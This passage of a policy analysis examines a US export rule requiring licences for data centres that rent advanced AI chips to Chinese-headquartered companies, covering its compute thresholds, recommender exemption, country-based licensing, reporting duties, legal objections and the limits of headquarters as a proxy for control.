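Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence to keep serving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that applying by then isn't enough. The INF Tech racks in Indonesia, at roughly 83 million TPP, would be well over the threshold if the arrangement is still running.

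The bureau reviews these licence applications case by case, but Katten says direct sales to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited pathway for less powerful chips. A Chinese company might therefore find it easier to get permission to rent a thousand top chips abroad than to buy them.

A supplier doesn't need a licence under this section if the restricted customers use the compute only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, according to the definition quoted by WilmerHale, and it can't generate new content, such as product descriptions.

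The word "exclusively" rules out a cluster that recommends videos by day and trains a model at night, but it doesn't give anyone a way to detect the training. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made, but the report still describes what the customer said it would do. Katten also found that the rule exempts operators serving recommender systems, although the explanation published with it says they may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

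All other uses count equally towards the threshold. Until an official reviews the application, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to run a customer-service chatbot is in the same position as one that rents as many to train a hacking model.

### Half the chips or 750 of them

The bureau bases its claim about past rentals on an older part of the regulations, section 744.23. As WilmerHale explains, the bureau says exporters needed a licence if a restricted company was buying the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its compute. Nvidia reportedly applies a similar limit, refusing to supply customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

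A limit on the share and a limit on the amount can give opposite answers. In each case below, one Chinese company rents H100s from a single data centre:

| Chips rented | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP | More than half? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 11.2 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | 16 million | No | Yes |
| 49,000 of 100,000 | 49% | 784 million | No | Yes |

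If this description of its policy is right, Nvidia would stop supplying the first operator but could keep supplying the third, which rents 70 times as many chips to the Chinese company. A customer's share shows how much the data centre depends on that customer. The amount rented is more useful for judging what the customer could train, so the new threshold is an improvement in that respect.

### Five countries and the UAE

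The rule also uses location. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment. The table shows how the location and headquarters tests combine for a new shipment of 10,000 H100s.

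| Data centre | Tenant | Licence because of the tenant? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, American company | French | No | No |
| Norway, American company | Chinese | Yes | No |
| Malaysia, Malaysian company | French | No | Yes |
| Malaysia, American company | French | No | No, but a monthly report |
| Malaysia, Malaysian company | Chinese | Yes | Yes |

The third and fourth rows could describe neighbouring buildings with the same chips and the same tenant. The difference suggests that the US government trusts its own companies to prevent diversion, or at least finds them easier to punish. It may not always want them to run data centres abroad, however. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting such data centres, but says there is no clear policy yet.

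The monthly reports are the part of the rule that most resembles a compute account. According to National Law Review, they must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the product, quantity, TPP and date. They are due on the first business day of the following month, far sooner than a climate inventory. But they cover only shipments to one group of companies in five countries, so they wouldn't show who later rents the compute. The bureau also has no obligation to share them with Malaysia or Brazil.

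Under separate terms for the UAE, advanced chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For a project like Stargate UAE, the need for a licence would depend on which companies are in the deal as well as where the chips are going.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the bureau may lack the authority to do this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise cloud companies that the export regulations didn't cover selling computing power, since the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

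The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On this view, the licence concerns the chips and their use, and the service is only one possible use. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because an export agency can reasonably ask what a buyer will do with a chip. It is weaker for a cluster already installed in Norway, where only the name on the contract changes. A court might well have to decide whether that change is a transfer.

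Companies have more reason to object to how the bureau treats past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that in 2025 the bureau said it wouldn't enforce restrictions on AI models that would have curbed such services to China. An operator might also cite the May 2026 guidance, but that protects only operators who were otherwise following the regulations, and whether they were is in dispute. The bureau asks companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

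Checking customers could be very burdensome. An operator has to know who owns its customers and, if those customers resell compute or supply models, something about the customers they serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for this information. If small customers are counted together, the operator in the earlier example would need to check the ownership of every start-up that rents ten chips.

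If a data centre can't or won't explain how it checks its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a supplier could avoid the rule by not asking questions. Operators can reduce the work of checking by limiting resale in their contracts and tracking compute by corporate group, as Katten suggests, but they would still rely mostly on customers' own statements about who is behind them.

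Enforcement is easiest against companies that still want American chips. A data centre that ignores the 90-day deadline faces "future export restrictions", which would hurt an operator planning to expand much more than one whose building is already full. The bureau can counter some evasion by notifying individual companies that they need a licence, and the rule still covers chips built into foreign-made servers. But a Chinese company could rent chips that don't fall under US law, if it could find enough of them.

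Host governments might object that an American agency now decides who may rent a computer in their country. The United States can reply that nobody has to buy American technology, although a country that wants the best AI chips has few alternatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give hosts a reason to cooperate, but they could also lead hosts to collect less information if having many Chinese tenants would bring penalties.

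Few governments seem to have responded publicly to the rule by early December 2026, and no detailed reply from Beijing appears to be available. Alibaba's dispute with Washington is over a separate measure, the listing of its subsidiary. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures would give Malaysia its own figures to compare with American ones.

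### Why headquarters are only a proxy for control

The headquarters test identifies who owns the tenant, which often but not always indicates who directs the training run. Suppose three companies each rent 2,000 H100s (32 million TPP) in Norway for a training run.

| Tenant | Who can change the run | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, with its own engineers and budget | Staff in Singapore | Yes |
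| Singapore company with Singaporean owners, whose engineers work in Shanghai | Staff in Shanghai | No, unless the compute is for a company from a listed country |
| French developer training a model that a Chinese company ordered | Staff in France, perhaps with the customer | Yes |

In the first case, the test assigns the company to China although the parent hasn't directed the run. The US government could reasonably reply that the parent might replace the subsidiary's managers at any time and demand the weights. That possibility may be enough to justify the test for an export control. An account of who directs runs would still attribute this run to Singapore and list the Chinese parent separately.

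The second case is a more serious problem because the company passes the test even though the Chinese government can give orders to the engineers in Shanghai. The bureau expects suppliers to ask about indirect ownership and control. Those questions might reveal a hidden Chinese parent, but they wouldn't help if the owners really were Singaporean.

The third case shows why the rule covers compute used "for" a listed company. A test based only on the tenant's headquarters would have missed the customer in China. The rule still doesn't distinguish between a customer that chose every detail of the training and one that only ordered a finished translation model.

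The headquarters test also treats every run by the same company alike. A supplier would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Cambodian bank for fraud detection, just as it would to rent them to a Chinese military contractor. The bureau could approve one application and refuse the other, but the test doesn't distinguish between them.

A proxy is still useful because a supplier can usually check a company's headquarters and ownership before it ships any chips, when there is no training run to examine yet. An accountant applying the control rule could use the headquarters test to choose which large contracts to examine first, and then find out who directs the training.
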